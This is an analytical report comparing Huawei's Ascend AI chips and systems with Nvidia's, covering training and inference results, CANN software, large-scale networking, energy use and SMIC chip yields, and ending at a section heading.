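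### Training models from scratch

Huawei's own papers are the best evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model from scratch. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, all active for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reached 52% utilization.

Much of the work went into keeping the chips busy. Huawei split the model's 94 layers across eight groups of chips, which handle each piece of work in sequence. The last group is idle until the first piece reaches it, and the first group runs out of work before the end. With eight groups and 16 pieces of work, the idle share is 7 ÷ (7 + 16), or about 30%. Huawei then gave each group six small slices of the model instead of one large one, so that work reached the last group sooner. This cut the idle share to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%.

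With that schedule and careful balancing, utilization was about 43%. Huawei raised it to 52%, mainly by merging kernels so the chips accessed memory less often and by letting chips exchange results while they calculated. The run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can spoil weeks of training. The paper attributes this to the model's design, so the lack of spikes is not direct evidence that the hardware was reliable.

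If the chips were 910Bs, as their 64 GB of memory suggests, the run would have taken about 73 days without interruptions:

- total work: 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations
- speed: 8,192 × 0.4 PFLOPS × 52% = 1,700 PFLOPS

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) covers a harder case, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Huawei started at 18.9% utilization on about 4,000 chips and reached 30.0% on about 6,000. Output per chip rose from roughly 150 tokens per second to 240.

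To find a model that suited its Ascend chips, Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs and picked a relatively wide one with 61 layers. It chose a wide model because the chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory bandwidth and link speed, and wide layers do more arithmetic for each byte moved. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2. Huawei also reorganized the traffic between the model's experts so that less of it crossed the slower links between servers.

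Huawei reported both results itself. It had designed the models, and its engineers could change any layer of the software. An outside laboratory usually wants to train a model it designed itself.

### DeepSeek's attempt with R2

DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* dates the reports to August 2025 and attributes the failure to unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's software layer. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

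This is consistent with the Pangu papers. Huawei had already trained a large model on thousands of Ascend chips by then, so the hardware was capable of it. But if Huawei's engineers could not get a leading customer's model through training, the method did not transfer easily. The reports do not break down the causes, so it is unclear how much of R2's trouble came from the chips and how much from CANN.

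### Post-training and smaller tests

The work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Shenzhen was post-training, which adjusts an existing model. The team updated all of the model's weights. Tom's Hardware reported that the team used at least 1,000 chips, and complained that the announcement gave no measure of efficiency. *SLAI T-Rex* provides one, the 34% utilization. The training also raised the model's average score on operations research problems, such as scheduling and routing, from 70% to 77%.

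The team's post-training was still a far smaller job than pre-training, the first and longest stage, which gives a model its general abilities. One stage of the post-training used 10,000 examples, while DeepSeek had pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens.

*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a comparison with Nvidia by a single team. Researchers from Tsinghua University, the AI company ModelBest and other institutions trained the same model of about a billion parameters on H100s and on Ascend 910s. Standard software reached 48.5% utilization on the H100 and 40.2% on the Ascend. Coding agents then wrote a new training program for each chip, which raised utilization to 50.8% and 46.4%.

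The paper does not specify which version of the Ascend 910 was tested. If a 910C reached the same shares of its peak performance as the tested chip, it would train this model at 67% of the H100's speed with standard software and at 74% with the AI-written program. But these tests used only two chips of each kind, so they leave out most of the communication and reliability problems of a large cluster.

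The table compares these runs. The last column is utilization multiplied by the chip's 16-bit peak, with the Pangu chips counted as 910Bs.

| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Utilization | TFLOPS delivered per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Ascend 910B (probable) | 8,192 | 52% | 210 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B (probable) | about 6,000 | 30% | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (post-training) | Ascend 910C | at least 1,000 | 34% | 270 |
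| MiniCPM5-1B, standard software | Ascend 910 | 2 | 40% | 160 (910B) or 320 (910C) |
| MiniCPM5-1B, standard software | Nvidia H100 | 2 | 48.5% | 480 |
| Beam | Nvidia B300 | – | 21% | 470 |

Only the two MiniCPM5 rows are directly comparable, since MoE models and large clusters both tend to lower utilization. Nvidia's datasheets can also be a poor guide to performance in real use. The B300's 16-bit peak is more than twice the H100's, but the two chips delivered about the same throughput here, though on very different jobs.

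### Serving DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026. In its technical report, DeepSeek said it had verified its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia reliance* (2026). That claim is narrower than the break with Nvidia described in news coverage, and it does not establish which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

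Huawei's claims were also mostly about inference. In a livestream hours after the release, it said the 950PR and 950DT had "day zero" support for the model, as Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. For training, Huawei offered reference software for fine-tuning, according to TrendForce.

Independent evidence supports the inference claim. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek had served part of its official traffic on Huawei hardware from the first day. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, add that CUDA and CANN were the only software stacks that ran the model properly at launch. Only CUDA had done so when DeepSeek released V3 and R1 a little over a year earlier. The article analyses how a 950DT divides up its work but does not compare its speed with that of Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis said in June 2026 that it had measured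 Huawei's performance and would publish a comparison with the H200 and B200.

There is less evidence about the GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *SLAI T-Rex* groups GLM-5's post-training with work built around Nvidia's or Google's chips, but this description comes from another team and does not establish which chips Z.ai used to train its models or uses to serve them.

Running a model on Ascend can be much harder for those without DeepSeek's resources. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the family, on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to make twelve corrections to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and switch off several features meant to increase speed. One fault silently corrupted the model's output.

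Under sustained load, the chips sometimes stopped with memory errors that Yu could not trace. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six, a queue built up and output fell.

Both versions eventually ran correctly. The study covers one server and two demanding models, and Yu did not run the same work on Nvidia chips, so it cannot give a ratio between the two. It does show that engineers' time can be a large part of the cost of an Ascend server, on top of the purchase price.

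### What CUDA has and CANN lacks

CUDA lets programmers write their own code for Nvidia chips, but most AI developers use it indirectly through a framework such as PyTorch, which uses Nvidia's libraries of fast kernels and its tools for connecting chips. Nvidia has built this software over about two decades, and new AI methods usually appear on it first.

CANN has a counterpart for most of these parts. Huawei released it in 2018 and began to open its source code in August 2025. CANN's main weaknesses are coverage and reliability. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch can build a new merged kernel when a model needs one. Yu found no equivalent in the Ascend software for serving models, so operations that Huawei had not prepared in advance ran in a slower, step-by-step mode. Many features worked alone but failed when combined, and error messages rarely identified the cause.

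Programming the chip directly also differs from programming in CUDA. Earlier Ascend chips use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction acts on a whole block of numbers. The programmer has to arrange those blocks and move them in and out of the chip's small internal memory. CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). The programmer writes instructions for one thread, which handles one small piece of the work, and the chip runs thousands of threads in groups. Each thread can fetch data from a different place, which makes irregular work easier to program.

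The Ascend 950 supports both styles. CANN Next, a new version of Huawei's software, organizes threads much as CUDA does, according to Zuhair's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers By Mimicking CUDA*. Zuhair also quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology firms were happier with the 950PR because it was more compatible with CUDA.

Compatibility here means that programmers can reuse their knowledge and much of their code's structure. CANN Next does not translate finished CUDA programs, and developers still have to tune their code because the best thread counts and block sizes are different on Ascend. SIMT could help most with operations such as sparse attention, whose scattered data slowed the 910C badly. It is unlikely to help much with the many older Ascend chips already in use.

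### Whether CANN can catch up

Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and exposed its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could plausibly do the same for Huawei's. These laboratories are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to get more out of each one. They also often publish their models, which lets Huawei learn early what its next chips need to run. Huawei's support for DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release is a sign that this process has begun.

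AI agents may speed up Ascend code. In tests by He and colleagues, agents improved utilization by 16% to 33% on Ascend but by 5% to 9% on the H100 for models that don't use a mixture of experts. The standard Ascend software had more room for improvement. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has since released *AscendGYM* (2026), a set of 48 kernels from real workloads for testing how well agents speed up Ascend code. However, *SLAI T-Rex* notes that agents have had far more CUDA code than Ascend code to learn from.

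Better software can quickly improve an AI chip's performance. Shan and colleagues report that the MI355X, made by Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, AMD, could barely run DeepSeek-V4-Pro at launch, and that better software raised its output more than a hundredfold in 26 days. A gain that large was possible only because the chip's initial performance was so poor.

Epoch AI still puts Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Their preference is strong evidence because they know both systems and have political reasons to favour Huawei. Nvidia's software is also improving. Between DeepSeek-V4's release in late April and early June 2026, the output of Nvidia's B200 on the Pro model rose by about 70% with no change to the chip.

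## Comparing whole systems

Huawei cannot get chips made on the most advanced process nodes, so it tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Xu said the company began work on its own linking technology in 2019 for this reason. In the Chinese trade press, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (Tao, 2026) put the gap between single chips at eight to ten years on some measures and argued that engineering whole systems could make up for it. Epoch AI considers whole systems the area where Huawei is arguably most competitive with Nvidia.

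The basic unit of comparison is the scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by a system's fastest network so that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's current domain, the NVL72, is a single rack of 72 chips. Each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others in its rack, but only 100 GB/s over a slower network to chips elsewhere. Huawei calls its domains SuperPoDs and groups of them SuperClusters. Its chips exchange data using Huawei's UnifiedBus protocol.

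### CloudMatrix 384 against one Nvidia rack

CloudMatrix 384 is a cloud service that runs on Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks. Huawei had installed more than 300 of these SuperPoDs by September 2025. A year later, more than 1,000 Ascend SuperPoDs were in use, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (Dong and Bai, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

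The network is non-blocking, meaning that all the chips can send data at full speed at once without overloading shared links. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within a server, and that sending data between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

The number 384 follows from the design of the switches. Each server holds eight Ascend chips and seven small switches. Each small switch has 16 links, which lead to 16 larger switches in separate racks. Each larger switch has 48 ports, enough for 48 servers:

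48 × 8 = 384 chips

A 49th server would have no port to plug into. Huawei would need another layer of switches, or switches with more ports, to build a larger non-blocking network.

Here is how CloudMatrix 384 compares with an NVL72 rack of B200s:

- 16-bit arithmetic: 300 PFLOPS against 162
- memory capacity: 49 TB against 13
- memory bandwidth: 1,230 TB/s against 576
- one-way link bandwidth per chip: 0.4 TB/s against 0.9

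Huawei's system has nearly twice the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200 rack, but it uses more than five times as many chips. The advantage disappears on work that can be done with 4-bit numbers. The 910C's fastest format is 8-bit integers (INT8), which gives the system about 580 PFLOPS, while the B200 rack reaches about 650 in FP4. Nvidia's customers can also buy a second rack, so comparing one Huawei system with one Nvidia system is a weak measure of the lead.

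### The larger systems

The table compares the systems that Huawei and Nvidia sell or have announced. Each Nvidia total is the speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips.

| System | Chips per domain | One-way bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | 580 | – | in use since 2025 |
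| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, smaller version | 1,024 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | in commercial use |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full size | 8,192 | 1.0 | 8,000 | 16,000 | due Q4 2026, no reported delivery |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | – | 8,000 | 16,000 | announced, chips due from Q1 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | 30,000 | 60,000 | planned in 2025 for Q4 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | 72 | 0.9 | 320 | 970 | shipping |
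| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | 1,260 | 2,520 | planned for H2 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | – | about 22,000 | expected in 2028 |

Xu said the full-size Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. But NVL144 was an earlier name for the Rubin NVL72, and 144 was the number of dies, with two in each package. If chips are counted as packages in both systems, Huawei needs 114 times as many to get 6.7 times the computing power.

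Xu also expected the Atlas 950 to stay ahead of the NVL576, which Nvidia then planned for 2027. That now looks doubtful for computing speed. If Rubin Ultra reaches the 38 PFLOPS that Epoch AI expects, an NVL576 will have about a third more FP4 speed than the full-size Atlas 950, with a fourteenth as many chips. Nvidia's Feynman generation could link 1,152 chips in one system.

Huawei planned to join 64 full-size Atlas 950s into a SuperCluster of about 524,000 chips, more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. Xu said it would have 1.3 times the computing power of Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI and was then the world's largest cluster. TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* pointed out that xAI and other American companies were already building clusters that would almost certainly be more powerful. A SuperCluster is not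 a single scale-up domain, so its chip count is comparable to those of other clusters, not to the 72 in an Nvidia rack.

### Has the Atlas 950 SuperPoD shipped?

Huawei has shipped a version of the Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the size it announced. In September 2025, Huawei Cloud (2025) said its CloudMatrix systems would grow from 384 chips to 8,192. The Atlas 950 that Huawei first showed in public in July 2026 had 16 compute cabinets with 64 chips each. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) described it as a 1,024-chip system, while Tao added that it could expand to 8,192.

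Huawei Cloud began renting out the 1,024-chip system in China on 30 September. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives its speed as 1,000 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4, which is what 1,024 Ascend 950s should deliver. Overseas customers got access on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

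By early December there was no public report of a customer receiving an 8,192-chip system, though a few weeks remained in the quarter. Despite its title, *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) is about a demonstration system with 1,024 chips.

Huawei seems to have scaled back the next generation too. In September it launched the Atlas 960E, which joins up to 4,096 chips instead of the 15,488 planned for the Atlas 960 (Huawei 2026). The announcement did not mention the larger system. Dong and Bai put the maximum at 4,096 chips for the new generation and 1,024 for the previous one. Huawei may still build the bigger versions, but an estimate of what customers can use in 2026 should be based on 1,024 chips per domain.

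### Why 72 and 8,192 are not comparable

Suppose the 72 chips in an NVL72 form two groups of 36, and every chip sends data to the other group at once. The network can carry all of it:

36 × 0.9 TB/s = 32 TB/s in each direction

Bisection bandwidth is the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other. In a non-blocking network, it equals the combined sending rate of half the chips, so programmers can place work on any chip in the rack without worrying about which chips are close together.

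The full-size Atlas 950 instead connects its chips in a hierarchy. Huawei joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the complete system. Neighbouring chips have the shortest and strongest connections. Data for a distant chip passes through several layers of links shared with traffic from many other chips.

Huawei's figure of 1 TB/s per chip is therefore an injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Unlike Nvidia's 0.9 TB/s, it does not guarantee that data will reach a distant chip at that rate. If the links between pods could carry only a fifth of what the chips inject, each chip would get 0.2 TB/s when all of them sent data to other pods. Huawei's advertised total of 16 PB/s has the same weakness, because it is the sum of what all the chips could send and receive (8,192 × 2 TB/s).

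Huawei does not publish the Atlas 950's bisection bandwidth or the bandwidth between pairs of chips at different distances, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much slower the distant connections are.

Nvidia's network also has a hierarchy once a job needs more than one rack, with bandwidth falling from 900 GB/s within a rack to 100 GB/s between racks. An 8,192-chip job on Blackwell would cover 114 racks. If Huawei's links between pods can carry more than a tenth of the data its chips send into the network, an Ascend chip could send more data to a distant part of the system than a Blackwell chip can. Huawei's design may therefore have an advantage for very large jobs. For a job that fits on 72 chips, Nvidia has faster chips and a more predictable network.

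Huawei's own projections suggest that chips do less work each in a larger system. Xu said the Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the Atlas 900 A3, with 21 times as many chips. Each chip would therefore do about a fifth less training work than a 910C, even though its peak speed in FP8 is higher than the 910C's in FP16. Huawei named no model for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the network and how much from the smaller compute dies.

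### Work that suits a large domain

Mixture-of-experts models are best suited to making up for slower chips by using more of them, because an operator can put different experts on different chips (expert parallelism). With more chips, each one holds fewer experts and has fewer weights to read, so slow memory and arithmetic matter less. The chips exchange many small messages, so the delay per message matters more than the link's bandwidth.

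The software still has to keep most of the traffic local. DeepSeek-R1 can route tokens to 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and a complete copy of the model fits easily within a 1,024-chip pod. Spreading it over eight pods would add long-distance traffic for little benefit, so the smaller Atlas 950 is at little disadvantage to the full-size one when serving a model like this.

Tensor parallelism is the form of parallelism least suited to a hierarchy. It splits individual matrix multiplications among chips, which must combine their partial results many times for each token. If those chips are in different pods, they will often sit idle waiting for one another. Combining partial results was one of the main causes of lost time when the Shenzhen team first tried to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

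Other methods depend less on a large domain. In data parallelism, each group of chips trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the groups compare results once per step. Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers among groups, as Huawei did with Pangu Ultra. Both methods put modest demands on the links between servers, so ordinary clusters can already handle them.

Large machines also break down more often. Tao notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, on about 16,000 chips, was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, an 8,192-chip system would stop about four times a day. TechNode reports Huawei's claim that its Ascend 950 cloud service can restore operations within 10 minutes of a failure and sustain a training run for 40 days. Four 10-minute stops would take up less than 3% of the day, not counting any work lost since the last saved copy.

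### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384

The most detailed evidence for Huawei's approach comes from Zuo and colleagues, engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow. They served DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

The engineers divided the system into separate pools for prefill, decode and caching. The cache holds the model's stored calculations for earlier text, and every chip can fetch it over UnifiedBus at about the same speed, so a scheduler can send a request to any free chip, even if a different chip processed the earlier text. For decode, the engineers spread the model over up to 320 dies (160 chips), with one expert on each die. They split requests into two batches so that the chips could calculate on one while exchanging data for the other. They also converted the model to INT8, and its accuracy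 across 16 benchmarks stayed close to that of DeepSeek's own service.

Each 910C processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. In decode, it produced 1,943 tokens per second while keeping the wait for each token under 50 milliseconds, which gave every user at least 20 tokens per second. When the engineers cut the maximum wait to 15 milliseconds, raising each user's minimum to about 67 tokens per second, output per chip fell to 538 tokens per second.

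The paper compares these results with DeepSeek's own service on Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. In decode, each H800 averaged 1,850 tokens per second, so the 910C was 5% faster. In prefill, each H800 averaged 4,026 tokens per second, not counting text already in the cache, and the 910C was 66% faster.

Zuo and colleagues emphasize a different measure, tokens per second for each TFLOPS of peak speed. In decode, the 910C scores 1.29 and the H800 scores 0.93 if its output is divided by its FP8 peak, so Huawei's advantage grows from 5% to 38%. But for the same output, a chip with a lower peak scores higher on this measure, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed. Per TB/s of bandwidth, the 910C's advantage is only about 10%.

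The conditions also differed. Huawei ran a test with prompts of a fixed length, whereas DeepSeek's figures come from a working service with varied requests. The H800s were in ordinary servers linked at only 50 GB/s, about an eighth of the speed of CloudMatrix's links. The results are good evidence that a fast network can let a 910C match an H800 on a suitable model. They do not cover the NVL72, whose chips are much faster than the H800 and have better links than CloudMatrix's.

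### Energy per operation

Connecting more chips takes more power, both for the chips and for the network. Copper cables use little energy but work only over short distances, and Xu said they could connect two cabinets at most. Huawei therefore uses optical links between cabinets, which need a module at each end to convert between electrical signals and light.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts and an NVL72 rack of B200s about 145. Dividing power by peak 16-bit speed gives the energy for one operation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

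- CloudMatrix 384: 559 kW ÷ 300 PFLOPS = 1.9 picojoules
- NVL72: 145 kW ÷ 162 PFLOPS = 0.9 picojoules

Huawei's CloudMatrix thus uses about 2.1 times as much energy per operation as the Nvidia rack, but the ratio depends on the workload. CloudMatrix draws 1.8 times as much power per TB/s of memory bandwidth, which matters more in decode. If the Nvidia rack can use FP4 while the 910Cs use INT8, the ratio per operation rises above four.

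Cheap electricity can offset part of this. Suppose an American operator pays 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and a Chinese operator pays 6. The Chinese operator would pay about $294,000 a year to power CloudMatrix 384, while the American operator would pay about $212,000 to power enough Nvidia racks to match its 16-bit speed. The Chinese operator's bill would still be 39% higher, and its electricity price would have to fall to about 4.3 cents to match the American bill.

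The $82,000 difference is small compared with the price of the hardware. If a 910C cost $20,000, Epoch AI's guess for the newer 950DT, the 384 chips would cost $7.7 million, and the extra electricity would add about 1% of that each year. Poor energy efficiency is a modest handicap in China, where power is plentiful. It matters more in countries where Huawei's customers pay the same for electricity as Nvidia's or have trouble getting enough of it.

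Both companies are working on efficiency. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. In the Atlas 960E, Huawei puts the optical parts within a few centimetres of the chips, a method called near-packaged optics. Huawei says 5,500 near-packaged units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 draws. Huawei's launch announcements for the Atlas 950 and 960E do not give either system's total power draw, so a similar calculation is not yet possible for them.

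## Finding what limits Chinese production

Huawei can only make up for weaker chips with larger systems if it has enough chips to fill them. Each Ascend 910C or 950DT needs two working compute dies, several stacks of HBM and time on a packaging line. Whichever of these is scarcest sets the output:

chips per year = the smallest of (good compute dies ÷ 2), (usable HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging capacity)

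The scarcest input limits how many chips China can produce, and getting more of any other input only adds to unused stock. Most of the evidence suggests that in 2026 the scarcest input for Huawei's chips that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the HBM itself. SMIC's manufacturing is the main reason each chip is weak, and it could become the limit on the number of chips later in the decade.

### What SMIC can make without EUV

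SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown, identified it in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits 224 million, so Nvidia gets about twice as many transistors from the same area of silicon.

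SMIC reached this density with DUV machines, which can print lines roughly 80 nm apart in one pass. The finest wires in N+3 are only 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre, so those layers need multipatterning, which lowers both yield and output. If a layer takes four passes instead of one, a lithography machine can process only a quarter as many wafers in the same time.

The spacing of its wires can make SMIC's N+3 process look better than it is. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found the spacing about 10% tighter than in Intel's newest processors, but called the comparison cherry-picked. Overall, N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's older N6 process. According to Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, N+3 has a much lower transistor density than Intel's 18A and does not match modern processes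 in speed or efficiency.

SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by only about 20%, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI expects it to be ready for the Ascend 970 in 2028, when TSMC plans to be producing 1.6 nm-class chips. China is trying to develop its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to be ready until after 2030. Until then, Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-equivalent process.

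### Yield and the size of a die

Yield is the share of dies that work. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to catch one:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of its dies work. That gives a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre:

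D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² = 0.26

A 665 mm² die, the size used in the 910C, would then have a yield of exp(−6.65 × 0.26), or about 18%. The table shows yields for other die sizes and for a better and a worse factory.

| Yield on a 137 mm² phone die | 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 800 mm² (near the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |

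Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows which row is right. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's 7 nm yields are below 50%, against 90% at TSMC, without giving the die sizes. A 50% yield would be very poor for a phone chip but quite good for a 665 mm² AI die. If the 50% figure applied to the AI die, the defect density would be only 0.10 per cm², and a 400 mm² die would yield 66%.

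The model also underestimates the yield of AI chips. These chips contain many copies of the same circuit, so designers can include spares and switch off any copies that fail. A die with one defect may therefore still be usable.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that although SMIC's N+3 process worked for phones, yields on much larger AI dies would probably be too low for it to be viable. Yet Epoch AI believes SMIC uses N+3 for Huawei's Ascend 950, which was already in mass production by March. Part of the explanation is that Huawei made the dies smaller.

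### Why the 950 has less computing power than the 910C

The 910C has two compute dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Total die area fell by 40%, and TPP, the export-control measure of computing power, fell by 37.5%. TPP per square millimetre is therefore almost the same, so the smaller dies account for the whole decline.

Huawei used some of the area for the new SIMT mode, which makes the chip easier to program, and added support for FP8 and FP4. These changes may help explain why the denser process didn't do better.

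Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of 665 mm² or 140 of 400 mm². With the 70% phone yield, each wafer would give:

- 910C: 80 × 18% = 14 good dies, enough for 7 chips with a combined TPP of about 90,000
- 950: 140 × 35% = 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips with a combined TPP of about 200,000

Huawei would get more than twice the computing power from each wafer by selling a weaker chip. At a factory with TSMC's reported 90% yield on small dies, the same change would raise the yield only from 60% to 74%, so Nvidia has much less reason to keep its dies small.

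McGuire explains the decline differently, suggesting that TSMC rather than SMIC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the dies in the 910B and 910C. On this view, the 950 is the first Ascend in years to reflect SMIC's capabilities. The two explanations fit together well because, if TSMC made the large dies, Huawei had to redesign the chip for a less reliable factory once that supply ended.

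### The dies TSMC made

TSMC made Huawei's Ascend dies believing that its customer was another Chinese firm, Sophgo. A teardown of an Ascend 910B then found that its die matched the Sophgo design. TSMC stopped the shipments, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it complied with the rules, according to Blablová and Rahman. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024.

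Estimates of the number of dies range from more than two million (Blablová and Rahman) to nearly three million (McGuire). SemiAnalysis counted 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two.

The $500 million price and the count of 2.9 million dies are consistent. If a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, with room for about four million dies. A yield of about 72%, which is plausible for TSMC, would give 2.9 million good dies. At the 18% yield from the example, the same wafers would have given Huawei only about 700,000.

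TechInsights also found compute dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in a teardown of the 910C, according to Notebookcheck, which cites Bloomberg. A teardown covers only a few chips, so it cannot show how many dies SMIC made.

Epoch AI's production figures allow a rough check of McGuire's claim. They imply that Huawei will have built about 300,000 910Bs and 1.04 million 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2026, which takes 2.4 million dies. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of chips fail in packaging, so Huawei would need about three million. TSMC's dies could have met nearly all of that need. But Huawei was also selling 910Bs earlier in 2024, so SMIC probably made at least some dies. McGuire is likely right that most came from TSMC. It is possible but unproven that "few or none" came from SMIC.

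In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out in about nine months, according to The Decoder.

### Whether SMIC's capacity is the limit

SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 and was still expanding. SMIC had received tools worth tens of billions of dollars and could buy foreign equipment, chemicals and materials despite the sanctions.

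Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 across all its models. If all of them were Ascend 950s, at 25 chips per wafer, they would need 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month, which is a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. In the table's worst case, where only 13% of the dies work, they would need about 14,000 wafers a month.

The same factories also make chips for Huawei's phones and for other customers. In July 2026, Liang and Li wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's 7nm capacity was a more immediate constraint than design ability. They were comparing it with design, so they did not necessarily mean that wafers were scarcer than memory. Wafers may well be the limit for a small designer with no priority at SMIC, even if Huawei has enough.

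SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). But the capacity figure covers the whole company, which makes far more than AI chips, including large numbers of mature-node chips, so it is weak evidence about SMIC's 7 nm lines.

Huawei is also building its own factories and has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier. In 2025, SemiAnalysis thought these factories could rival or surpass SMIC's capacity by 2026, according to The Decoder. That much capacity would make a wafer shortage less likely, but there is little public evidence on whether the factories have reached it.

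Low yield is also less of a financial problem for AI chips than for most products. If SMIC charges $15,000 per wafer and each wafer yields 50 good dies, the two dies in a 950 would cost about $600. The 950DT sells for perhaps $20,000 to $32,000. At the same wafer price, the compute dies in a 910C would cost only about $2,100 even at 18% yield. Huawei can afford to throw away most of its dies as long as it can get enough wafers.

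Packaging is harder to assess. Epoch AI assumes an 80% yield, and Notebookcheck described the 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and prone to heat problems. If packaging or compute dies prove scarcer than HBM, Epoch AI's output forecasts become upper limits.

### The stockpile of foreign HBM

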